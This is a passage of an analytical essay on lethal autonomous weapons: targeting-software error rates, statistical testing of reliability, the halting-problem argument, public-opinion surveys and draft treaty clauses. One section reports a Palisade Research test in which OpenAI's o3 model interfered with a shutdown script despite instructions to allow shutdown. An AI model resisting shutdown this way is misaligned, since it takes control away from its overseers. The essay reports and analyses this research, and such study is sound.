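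Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. A former defence minister said the tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*. How much this shows about safety depends on how many tests there were. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September thought full autonomy was premature, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

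### Software that recommends targets

The best-known error rate in this debate comes from a decision-support system. *Lavender*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that Israeli software of that name had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90% of the time. They also said that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

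If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly included. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the number could be roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The rate measures how often the army's own checkers judged that someone on the list did not belong to an armed group. It does not measure civilian deaths, since an attack on a correctly marked man at home can also kill his family, or legal status, since some members of such groups do no fighting.

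Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Maven, the US military's targeting software, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, though the figure may be some years old. This rate measures how well Maven labels objects in images before any human check, so it is not directly comparable to Lavender's 90%. The article is mainly about a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which people have blamed on outdated data. If they are right, a perfect image classifier might have made no difference, because the database had the building's location right but its description was out of date.

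In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) investigated early American use of the Maven software in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after its introduction. The investigation found no evidence that the software reduced this harm. This rise does not show that Maven was the cause, because armed forces may also have struck more often, or under looser rules, in the same years. But it counts against the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer, and the burden of proof is on those who make that claim.

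### Frontier models and their instructions

Even a frontier language model that recognized targets well might not stay within the limits its users had set. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave several models a series of maths problems on a computer and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown.

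The result measures disobedience by an outdated model in one artificial setting, so commanders cannot use it to estimate how often a current model would attack outside its assigned area. It does show that accuracy and obedience are separate properties. A more capable model may find more ways around a restriction, so developers cannot assume that improving accuracy will also improve obedience.

### How many trials it takes

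Suppose the army wants to show that its munition attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 attacks. It runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

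After 300 trials without a failure, the army can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials if the munition never fails, 4,700 if it fails once, and 6,300 if it fails twice. The former minister's claim about Crimea looks weak by this measure, because if Ukraine ran 20 tests and none killed a civilian, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

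The equal-performance test is harder to satisfy because the army has to measure both the machine and a soldier. The next table shows how many trials each would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of finding one that isn't there.

| Error rate of the worse performer | Error rate of the better performer | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | about 1,100 |
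| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

In the last row, as in the first, one performer makes twice as many errors as the other, but detecting the difference takes about twenty times as many trials because errors are rarer. As machines and soldiers both improve, showing which is better takes more trials, so progress on performance can make the objection about proof harder to answer.

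Testers need fewer trials if they show the same scenes to the gunners and the munition. Suppose gunners err on 5% of scenes and the munition on 4%, with both erring on the same 3% of scenes. Only the scenes on which their results differ help show which is more accurate, and about 2,400 scenes would be enough, instead of 6,700 trials for each. An army could run a test of that size. It would still need to know the right answer for every scene, and to find gunners who behave in a trial as they would under fire.

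Trials of the munition also have to count wrong targets as failures, even when every component worked. A landmine could pass 3,000 trials without a malfunction and still kill a child. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, how consistently a system works as intended, from predictability, whether its user knows what will happen in particular circumstances.

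### Why war spoils the arithmetic

The calculations assume independent trials. If the army runs 100 trials a night for 30 nights, and each night's weather and light determine how the munition performs, then in the extreme case it has effectively run 30 trials rather than 3,000. Its upper bound would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The trials must also resemble the war for their results to apply. Suppose the munition errs in 0.05% of attacks in clear air and 5% in smoke. If 1% of trials have smoke, its error rate is just under 1 in 1,000, and it passes. In a battle with smoke in 30% of attacks, the same munition has an error rate of about 1.5%, or 15 times as high. Testers could measure smoke separately if they thought of it. But the ICRC points out that they cannot try every input, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tested. Simulations add more scenes, but their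 designers must foresee the situations that matter.

Recognition errors are a much worse problem when an enemy is trying to cause them. The ICRC cites researchers who put small stickers on a stop sign and caused an image-recognition system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Few people try to trick self-driving cars, but a commander in war should assume that the enemy is always trying to trick his weapons. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine set out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. A low average error rate is little protection, because an enemy who discovers the one scene in 1,000 on which a munition fails can reproduce that scene on every road.

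Engineers retrain the software to counter new tricks, a process CSIS describes as continuous. A Ukrainian company that detects aircraft by their sound needs about a week to collect recordings of a new type before it can retrain its model. Strictly, each new version of a targeting model needs its own trials, because retraining can break something that used to work. An army that updated its munition weekly would need 3,000 clean trials a week to keep its claim of 1 in 1,000. In practice it would carry over some confidence from the earlier version, but it would have to judge how much, because this can't be calculated from the number of trials. It could also freeze the software and test that version thoroughly, but the enemy would have learned to fool it.

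After a real attack, investigators often can't establish who the dead were. Suppose they look into 1,000 deaths and find that 760 of the dead were fighters and 40 were civilians, but can't classify the other 200. The share of civilians is then between 4% and 24%. An army that counts the unclassified dead as fighters will report 4%. With that much uncertainty, investigators can't distinguish a 4% error rate from a 5% one, however many attacks they include.

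Proof may still be possible. An army could fly the munition over real battlefields with its warhead disarmed and record what it would have attacked while human crews did the fighting. This would provide thousands of realistic trials without endangering anyone new, although the enemy would not yet have a reason to study the munition's weaknesses. Restricting where a weapon operates also helps. The ICRC observes that airspace and the undersea are less complex than most environments, and that limits on time and area make a system more predictable. Attacks on incoming missiles are also easier to assess afterwards, because nobody has to determine whether the target was a civilian. But the ICRC notes that existing air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

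The objection that nobody can show how well a weapon performs will therefore probably weaken unevenly, and later than the objection to its performance. Machine learning might produce a munition that outperforms gunners on village roads years before anyone could demonstrate that it does.

### The argument from the halting problem

*Warfare* records a controversy over whether machines will ever be able to satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality. Some philosophers doubt it because they think nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) relies instead on a theorem about computers.

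Englert and colleagues imagine an engineer, formerly a criminal, who has written the software for a railway switch. On some input, such as a particular date, the software might send a train into a group of workers. She gives the complete code to the robot guarding her, so it has all the information there is. The robot must release her if the code is harmless and keep her in custody if it is not. One choice is always right, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can make the right choice for every possible piece of switch software.

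The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. If some program could, a programmer could use it as a tester inside a second, contrary program. The contrary program takes any program's code and runs the tester to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. It then runs for ever if the tester's output is yes, and stops if the output is no. When the contrary program is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the tester's output says it will do. This contradicts the assumption that the tester is right in every case, so the tester cannot exist.

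Englert and colleagues show that it would not help if the engineer promised that her software always finishes quickly. She could hide another program inside the switch software. When the switch receives an input *n* characters long, it runs the hidden program for *n* steps and diverts the train into the workers only if the hidden program has stopped by then. The switch always responds promptly, but whether it will ever kill anyone depends on whether the hidden program ever stops, which no general method can determine.

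In their military version, terrorists take over the autopilots of road convoys. Drones inspect each convoy's software and must destroy the convoy if and only if the software is malicious. By the same reasoning, no drone can get every case right.

The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on whether a munition can tell a carrier from a bus, because it concerns the worst case. A program that errs once in a billion attacks still "cannot always" decide correctly, though armies would welcome that error rate. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial, and that "most cases" is hard to define when there are infinitely many. The munition also does not need to analyze an enemy's software. It has to classify an image within seconds, and its mistakes come from dust and poor training data.

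Even in the convoy example, the theorem does not make killing innocent people unavoidable. A drone could run the suspect software on one input after another, and attack only if it found an input that made the software cause a crash. If its simulation was accurate, it would never destroy an innocent convoy, because it would never find such an input. If it had to stop looking after an hour, it would let some guilty convoys go. Designers can therefore choose to make a machine err towards holding fire.

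Englert and colleagues explicitly decline to address whether the theorem also limits soldiers. If a computer could in principle compute everything a human brain does, the theorem limits soldiers equally. If brains can do more, someone would have to show that this extra ability lets an officer read any program and always say what it will do, and the history of software bugs suggests that it doesn't. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that three simpler dilemmas in their paper, in which someone lacks information or has only bad options, defeat people and robots alike. So the argument shows that no machine can always act rightly, but not that a machine must do worse than a competent soldier.

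They worry that a government could abuse the theorem by excusing a massacre as a mathematically unavoidable error. They also recommend that manufacturers supply a proof, which a computer can check, that the software meets its specification. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out a universal checker but not a proof for one program written with proof in mind. Such proofs could replace some of the 3,000 trials. They would not help with the requirement not to attack anyone who is surrendering, because nobody has defined what surrender looks like to a camera.

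### Whether proportionality has a right answer

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), who teaches at West Point, makes a less formal case for the difficulty. One rule in the First Additional Protocol requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could forbid a great deal or hardly anything. The word's meaning depends on social norms, which differ between communities. Soldiers pick up such meanings without being able to define them, but Schieman argues that a programmer has to make them explicit.

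This last point applies less to models that learn from examples, but such a model picks up the usage of whoever supplied the examples. If it learned "reasonable" from a single army's lawyers, it would learn that army's standard. Schieman does not think the problems are insurmountable, and treats the matter as something to test by experiment.

Testers can score a machine's judgments of proportionality in the many cases that are not hard. Nobody thinks that an army may flatten an occupied clinic to destroy one lorry, or that it must spare a missile launcher about to fire because the blast would break a farmer's window. Officers and lawyers disagree about hard cases, so perhaps these have no correct answer, and more research will never produce one. Even if so, a machine that failed the clear cases would be unfit.

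Testers can also look for incoherence, which doesn't require a right answer to compare against. If a machine rejects a strike that would kill two villagers but approves the same strike when it would kill ten, at least one of those decisions is wrong. Human judges could take the same test, and some would probably fail it.

For disputed cases, testers might compare the machine with a panel of officers and lawyers. Suppose 20 panelists judge 200 strikes, and a typical member disagrees with the majority in 15% of them. A machine that disagrees in only 10% matches the majority view more often than the typical member does. This measures agreement, not correctness, and panelists from one army may share a bias that local villagers, who are not on the panel, would notice at once. But the legal standard of what a reasonable commander would do also depends on agreement among a particular group of people.

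If the disputed cases have no correct answer, neither a machine nor an officer can perform better on them, so poor performance is no longer a reason to prefer the officer. The claim that there is no correct answer therefore undermines the argument it was meant to support. A critic could still insist that, where the law leaves the choice open, a person should make it and defend it to the villagers afterwards. Engineers cannot remove that objection, but it belongs to the moral ground because it concerns who is entitled to decide.

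## Whether public opposition depends on how well the weapons work

In most countries where pollsters have asked, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them, and campaigners for a ban cite these polls. This opposition should shrink as the weapons improve if people object mainly on the technical ground that the weapons will hit the wrong targets, but it should last if they object on the moral ground that a machine should not decide whom to kill.

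Public attitudes may also matter in law because of the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare and reappears in the First Additional Protocol. Under the clause, where no treaty covers a case, people still have the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think this binds states, so that a weapon the public conscience condemns is unlawful even if no treaty bans it. Others think it is only a reminder that customary law still applies, or a guide for judges when a treaty is unclear. Human Rights Watch invoked the clause against autonomous weapons in 2012. Any reading that gives public conscience a role requires evidence of what it dictates.

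### The reasons opponents choose

In several surveys, the polling company Ipsos has used the same question to ask how people feel about the use of fully autonomous weapons in war. The question explained that these weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports a poll of 20,505 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On average, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion. Supporters outnumbered opponents only in India.

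Ipsos then asked the opponents for their reasons:

- 66% said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.
- 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.
- 42% worried about technical failures.
- 24% said the weapons would be illegal.

Opponents gave the moral reason most often, but many gave more than one reason. At least 8% of opponents, and possibly as many as 42%, chose both the moral reason and technical failure. So between 24% and 58% of opponents, or roughly 15–35% of everyone polled, gave the moral reason without the technical one.

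Even people who agree that machines should not be allowed to kill might accept a more accurate weapon. The question did not mention error rates, so they may be picturing a machine that kills the wrong people. To find out, a researcher has to describe a weapon that works well and see who still objects.

### Effectiveness, troops and rivals

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, asked Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013 and found that about 55% opposed them. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question but gave some respondents scenarios in which the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Among respondents who read no scenario, 48% were opposed and 38% in favour. Opposition was weaker among those who read one, so Horowitz called it "contextual" and thought it too early to say that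 the weapons violate the Martens Clause.

In her 2016 reply in Duck of Minerva, *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter describes the respondents who read the scenarios as only "somewhat less averse" and says that 50% of them remained opposed. She gives a lower figure, 48%, for people who read no scenario, so the two figures probably do not measure the same thing. Other researchers call the drop in opposition substantial.

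She also objected to the method. Horowitz's scenarios mentioned only the weapons' advantages, and he did not test how supporters respond to reading about slaughtered civilians or weapons out of control. Her more fundamental objection is that public conscience differs from public opinion. Some people will approve of torture if a survey stipulates that it would stop a bomb, but she thinks this shows only that they can set aside a moral belief they still hold. She thinks researchers should ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers. When she did so, most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles and some fears about the future.

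Her complaint about one-sided scenarios is fair. Her distinction between conscience and opinion also helps interpret a 2025 Gallup poll. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when the question included the premise that another country was building them. A rival's programme doesn't make a weapon more accurate or its use more respectful of victims, so people who change their minds for this reason may still think the weapons are wrong.

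But a question without a scenario isn't fully neutral, because people supply their own assumptions about how often the machine will err. Carpenter also accepts that protecting civilians is a moral reason to support the weapons, not a pragmatic one. By her own account, then, people who accept an autonomous weapon because it would kill fewer civilians may be acting on conscience. Horowitz's scenarios could not show this because they concerned military success and the safety of American troops.

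### When the machine hits fewer civilians

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, varied the risk to civilians directly. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story in which a UN-mandated force learns of a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot chooses the target, or one whose software does. Some participants read nothing about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents. Others read that data from earlier operations showed this risk was the same for both drones, or either modestly or much higher for the piloted one. Participants could at first answer "neither", but then had to pick a drone.

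The next table shows their choices. The study reports the 7% and the odds ratios between neighbouring groups. The other percentages are approximate, calculated from these figures.

| What participants read about mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone | Chose the piloted drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 93% |
| Equal risk | 13% | 87% |
| Piloted drone modestly riskier | 61% | 39% |
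| Piloted drone much riskier | 66% | 34% |

At equal risk, 87% still wanted a human to choose the target, so most people's preference passes a version of the equal-performance test in which the human is a drone pilot. A modest advantage for the machine reduced this group to 39%. Slightly better performance therefore removed about 55% of the original opposition, but about 40% of it remained even when the machine performed much better.

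A preference can be very common but weak. If two jobs pay the same, nearly everyone may choose the one with the shorter commute, and most may change their minds for a small raise. About half of these participants seem to have treated human control similarly, as something that matters but that a modest reduction in civilian risk outweighs. Philosophers who think the loss of human control counts against the weapons, but can be outweighed, could easily accept this result. At most a third of the sample agrees with those who reject delegation under any circumstances.

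These figures describe choices between two drones, and someone may choose the autonomous one as the lesser evil while still wanting a treaty against both. The sample was also better educated than the American population. But the main result seems to hold in other countries and for enemies other than terrorists. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the enemy. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

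The American experiment also tested the responsibility gap. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This group was not significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. When participants who had read nothing about risk explained their choice in their own words, only 8 of 216 mentioned responsibility. In the Ipsos poll, 53% of opponents picked it from a list of reasons. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the difference in results suggests that offering a list can make a concern look more important than it is.

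### Three statements of principle

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, studied 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They measured principled opposition by how strongly people agreed with three statements:

- Machines should never be allowed to make decisions about life and death without human control.
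- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable.

The same people rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system ranked last in every country. The next table gives some average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

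| | Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | Appropriateness of analysing satellite images | Appropriateness of the fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.08 | 3.89 |

People in these countries agree strongly with an absolute principle but are, on average, close to neutral about a system that seems to violate it. Perhaps the words "defence system" and "enemy units" made them think of shooting down missiles, or perhaps people endorse "never" in the abstract more readily than they apply it. Jungherr and colleagues found that principled opposition had almost no association with support across all six uses (a standardised coefficient of −0.02). It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system (−0.17), but believing that AI benefits society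 predicted higher support about four times as strongly (0.74). The researchers suspect that principled opposition would be more strongly linked to lower support if the question described an offensive weapon.

This survey cannot show whether the opposition depends on performance. Jungherr and colleagues say that their statements capture moral rejection, and that testing conditional opposition would require questions that vary expected performance, legality, civilian harm or strategic consequences. The survey did not test, for example, whether a German who fully agrees that machines should never decide about life and death would abandon that view on learning that the machine kills half as many civilians. It also took place only once, so it cannot show cause and effect.

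People who agree with a moral statement against the weapons may also have objections that depend on how well the weapons work. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish between whether people hold a view with moral conviction and whether that view concerns the weapon's inherent features or its results, which the Ipsos list does not separate. For example, someone may be morally certain that the weapons are wrong because they will kill children. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

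### Why a third still said no

About a third of the participants in the American drone experiment chose the piloted drone even though they had read that it was much more likely to hit civilians. They may have acted on a moral principle, but they may also have disbelieved the figures or felt an unease that would fade with familiarity.

Disbelief is plausible, because most people start with a low opinion of the machine. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of misidentification, the average answers were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. For each percentage point that people's estimates moved in the machine's favour, the odds of choosing it rose by about 3.6%. At that rate, closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9. This fits well with the main experiment, where reading that the risks were equal doubled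 the odds, though that result did not hold in every check, such as reweighting the sample.

The same arithmetic suggests that stating a risk does more than correct people's beliefs. A modest stated advantage for the machine multiplied the odds by ten, while people's own estimates would have to differ by about 66 points to have the same effect. Those estimates are rough guesses, and noise in them would make accuracy seem less important than it is. Still, participants who read a sentence comparing error rates may well have thought they were supposed to decide on that basis. If so, the experiment overstates how much this information would reduce opposition outside a survey, and Carpenter's worry about leading questions applies here too.

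Disbelief cannot explain all of the opposition, because people whose own estimates gave the two drones about the same risk still tended to prefer the piloted one, and they presumably believed their own estimates. But this only shows what people prefer when performance is equal, so it does not settle why they refuse a machine that is said to be much better. The researchers asked participants to recall the percentage they had read, which tests attention rather than belief. Asking participants for their own estimate after they had read the scenario would help to separate those who doubt the stated performance from those who object on principle.

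A large advantage for the machine won over few more people than a modest one, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the remaining opponents had been weighing accuracy against human control, the larger advantage should have persuaded more of them. People who objected on absolute principle would not have changed their minds, and neither would people who disbelieved both figures.

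Some answers do sound principled. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that humans have compassion and computers don't. A month later, the researchers measured concern for dignity with three questions, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Participants who scored higher were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone, but this association was no longer significant in the groups that had read that the machine made fewer errors. It seems, then, that fewer civilian deaths can outweigh this concern for many people who have it.

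Research on other weapons makes it more credible that public aversion to autonomous weapons is partly categorical, meaning that some of it does not depend on how well they work. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports an experiment that randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of a strike. Casualties mattered most to the American respondents, but the type of weapon also strongly affected their judgments, whatever the other features of the strike. The experiment does not show whether autonomous weapons produce the same reaction.

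Familiarity is the hardest explanation to test, because only a study that followed the same people for years as the weapons spread could show whether it reduces opposition. Opposition in the Ipsos polls rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and was still 61% two years later. Opposition did not fade, but few respondents could have become familiar with the weapons in those years. Younger people were less opposed (54% of those under 35, against 69% of those aged 50 to 74), perhaps because they are more used to software, or perhaps because young people have always differed from older people on such questions. The strong link between liking AI and accepting its military uses also suggests that everyday experience could change attitudes.

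### From attitudes to ethics

This evidence cannot settle whether it is true that a machine must never choose whom to kill. The people who hold to that principle even when the machine saves civilians could all be sincere and still be wrong, as large majorities have been about other moral questions. Many others drop the principle in that case, but that does not refute it. They may be right that it matters less than the lives saved, though it still matters, or they may just have been swayed by the number.

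Public attitudes bear directly on arguments that take them as premises, such as Sparrow's fallback argument that killing by machine expresses contempt because people widely understand it that way. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% thought that being killed by the autonomous drone was less ethical than being killed by the piloted one, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Some of them may think that any death by drone is undignified. Even so, Americans do not seem to share the understanding that Sparrow's argument requires, at least when the alternative is a remote pilot. The result also gives little support to Rosert and Sauer's hope that dignity will make the better public argument, although a campaigner could appeal to the 41% without mentioning dignity.

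Public attitudes also count directly under the Martens Clause. A lawyer who thinks the clause binding can cite majorities against the weapons in many countries. The lawyer can also fairly reply to Horowitz that a wish to protect one's own troops is not a dictate of conscience, though the wish to spare civilians surely is. The drone experiments suggest that if an army could prove its munition hit fewer civilians than a human operator did, much of the public would prefer the munition for that reason, which ought to count under the clause. The lawyer would then have to argue from the conscience of a minority, or show that the public had been wrong to believe the army's figures.

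## What rules each ground supports

A government that wants to restrict autonomous weapons has to write down what it forbids, when the restriction ends and who can grant exceptions. Its reasons for the restriction affect all three. If it fears that a munition will mistake buses for troop carriers, it should be willing to permit one that proves reliable, but if it thinks no machine should choose whom to kill, no test result will change the rule it wants.

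### Two sample clauses

A clause based on the technical ground might read:

> **Clause A.** A party may use an autonomous weapon system on land only with a certificate from an independent testing body. The body shall issue a certificate only if realistic trials show, with 95% confidence, that the system strikes protected people or objects in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. Each certificate covers one software version and one type of terrain, and lapses after two years. No deployment may last longer than 30 minutes or cover more than five square kilometres. The parties shall review these limits every five years.

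A clause based on the moral ground could be much shorter:

> **Clause B.** No party may use a weapon to kill people unless a human has decided to attack those particular people. No test result, certificate or military emergency permits an exception.

Engineers could end most of the restriction in Clause A, one munition at a time, by building munitions that pass the test. The testing body would decide whether each one passed, but governments would first have to set the pass mark, and the technical ground doesn't establish that it should be 1 in 1,000. Clause B would end only if governments amended the treaty or left it. Its last sentence also makes the ban absolute. Someone who thinks the moral objection can be outweighed would delete the words about emergencies, and would then have to specify how many lives an exception must save.

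Manufacturers could exploit Clause A by submitting many slightly different versions of a munition. To pass, a munition must complete about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If its maker submitted 14 versions, each with its own trials, the chance that at least one would pass is about 50%. The trials would be expensive with real flights but cheap in simulation, so the clause would need a limit on resubmissions.

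Inspectors could check compliance with Clause A by comparing the software in a stored or captured munition with the certified version. They would also need to see the trial records, which many armies would refuse to show. Türkiye said in September 2026 that nothing in the CCW experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day.

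Clause B is harder to check, because an army could require an officer's approval one day and switch the same drone to autonomous attack the next. A treaty could require armies to record each approval, including its time and the image the officer saw. Investigators could then catch the crudest violations, such as an officer approving 60 attacks in a minute, which leaves one second for each and no time for a serious decision. But the records would not show whether an officer who had 40 seconds for an attack used them to think about it.

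The effect of a review date depends on what happens when governments disagree. Suppose Clause A expired after five years unless the parties renewed it by consensus, which is how the CCW takes decisions. Any state that wanted the weapons could then end the restriction by refusing to renew it. If the clause instead continued until the parties agreed to change it, one state could keep it in force long after testers everywhere thought it unnecessary. Someone who supports restriction on technical grounds could reasonably prefer either arrangement, depending on whether they worry more about the restriction ending too early or lasting too long. Someone who supports it on moral grounds has a reason to reject automatic expiry, though they might still want reviews to close loopholes.

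### The Red Cross's three proposals

The ICRC (2021) combined both kinds of clause. It had asked for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 but had left open whether those limits should be legally binding. In May 2021 it called for new binding rules in three parts.

The ICRC would first ban unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, mainly because they are indiscriminate. A commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot direct the weapon at a lawful target. The ICRC is especially worried about machine learning, because people may be unable to explain how the software works and the software might change its own targeting during use.

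This ban rests on the technical ground but has no expiry date and needs none, because it stops covering a munition once engineers can sufficiently predict what the munition will do. A permanent rule can therefore rest on an objection that may be temporary. Disputes would be about the word "sufficiently", which the ICRC does not quantify and which each army's own lawyers would probably interpret in practice.

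The ICRC's second proposal would ban systems that target people. Its ethical reasons are that such systems lead to a loss of human agency, moral responsibility, dignity and restraint. Its legal reasons are that whether someone is a lawful target can change from one minute to the next, and a target profile cannot easily capture this. If a machine learned to recognise surrender and civilians' changing roles as well as a good soldier does, the legal reasons would be much weaker, but the ethical ones would still apply.

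The ICRC's ban covers only autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC thinks its ethical concerns are most acute for those weapons but apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers human beings. It notes that people who say an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies often leave unclear which of these weapons they would forbid. The munition over the village road targets carriers, so the ban would apparently permit it to kill the three soldiers inside one. Anyone who accepts the argument from dignity will think those soldiers deserve the same protection as three soldiers on foot. But a ban that protected them would also cover existing weapons that find crewed tanks and warships by themselves, and armies would be much less likely to accept it.

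The third proposal would regulate the remaining systems by requiring human supervision and limiting their targets, duration, area, number of strikes and places of use. The ICRC would allow attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and radars. A personnel carrier qualifies, but a bus does not, because it may take soldiers to the front in the morning and carry villagers in the afternoon. The ICRC also warns that a civilian bus could trigger a weapon designed to detect personnel carriers, and suggests confining these weapons to places without civilians. The munition would probably break these limits while buses were running, but might comply if the commander could close the road.

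The ICRC would compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use weapons whose targets they choose, and it rejects comparing a machine's performance with a soldier's. This seems right, because a commander decides to launch in both cases, and testers could measure the results under Clause A. But the ICRC then asserts that autonomous weapons always make it harder for people to anticipate and limit the effects of attacks, an empirical claim for which it gives no measurements.

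By August 2026 the ICRC was defending the second ban differently. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a clause to forbid "in all circumstances" any system that is triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents a person. This wording is more specific than that of 2021 because it describes what sets the weapon off, but its aim is still to stop autonomous weapons from targeting people. The paper mentioned ethical concerns in general terms, but its three specific reasons for the clause were that the weapons would probably break humanitarian law, that police forces might adopt them, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. All three reasons are contingent, and they gave diplomats with no interest in dignity more reason to vote for the ban.

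### What the American directive requires

The United States already has the kind of rules that the technical ground supports. The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Testers must check the weapon again if software changes, including those from machine learning, alter how it operates.

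Three senior defence officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some systems don't need the review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided they fire at objects. Autonomous guns that fire at people would need the review, but the directive does not forbid them.

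The directive resembles Clause A but lacks its number, independent testers and expiry dates. The officials who judge whether a weapon is ready work for the department that wants to use it. They might still be strict, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target may attack Americans, but a foreign government cannot check their judgement.

### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements of a possible instrument. The next table classifies the main provisions in the group's drafts, and the ban proposed by the ICRC, by the ground that best explains each. It also shows what happened to each in the text that the group agreed on 4 September 2026.

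| Provision | Ground | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Technical | Weakened or cut |
| Weapons must be predictable, reliable and traceable | Technical | Cut |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Technical | Cut |
| Attacks only on military objectives by nature | Technical | Cut before August |
| Human judgement and control | Mostly technical | Kept |
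| Due regard for ethical considerations | Moral | Cut |
| No weapons that target people | Both | Missing, despite the ICRC's request |

The draft that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had reached by December 2025 treats human control as a means to lawful conduct. It says that human judgement and control is "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. If a machine could one day ensure lawful conduct by itself, this wording would give no further reason to keep a person involved. Only the draft's reference to ethical considerations and its version of the Martens Clause, with its principles of humanity, leave much room for the moral ground.

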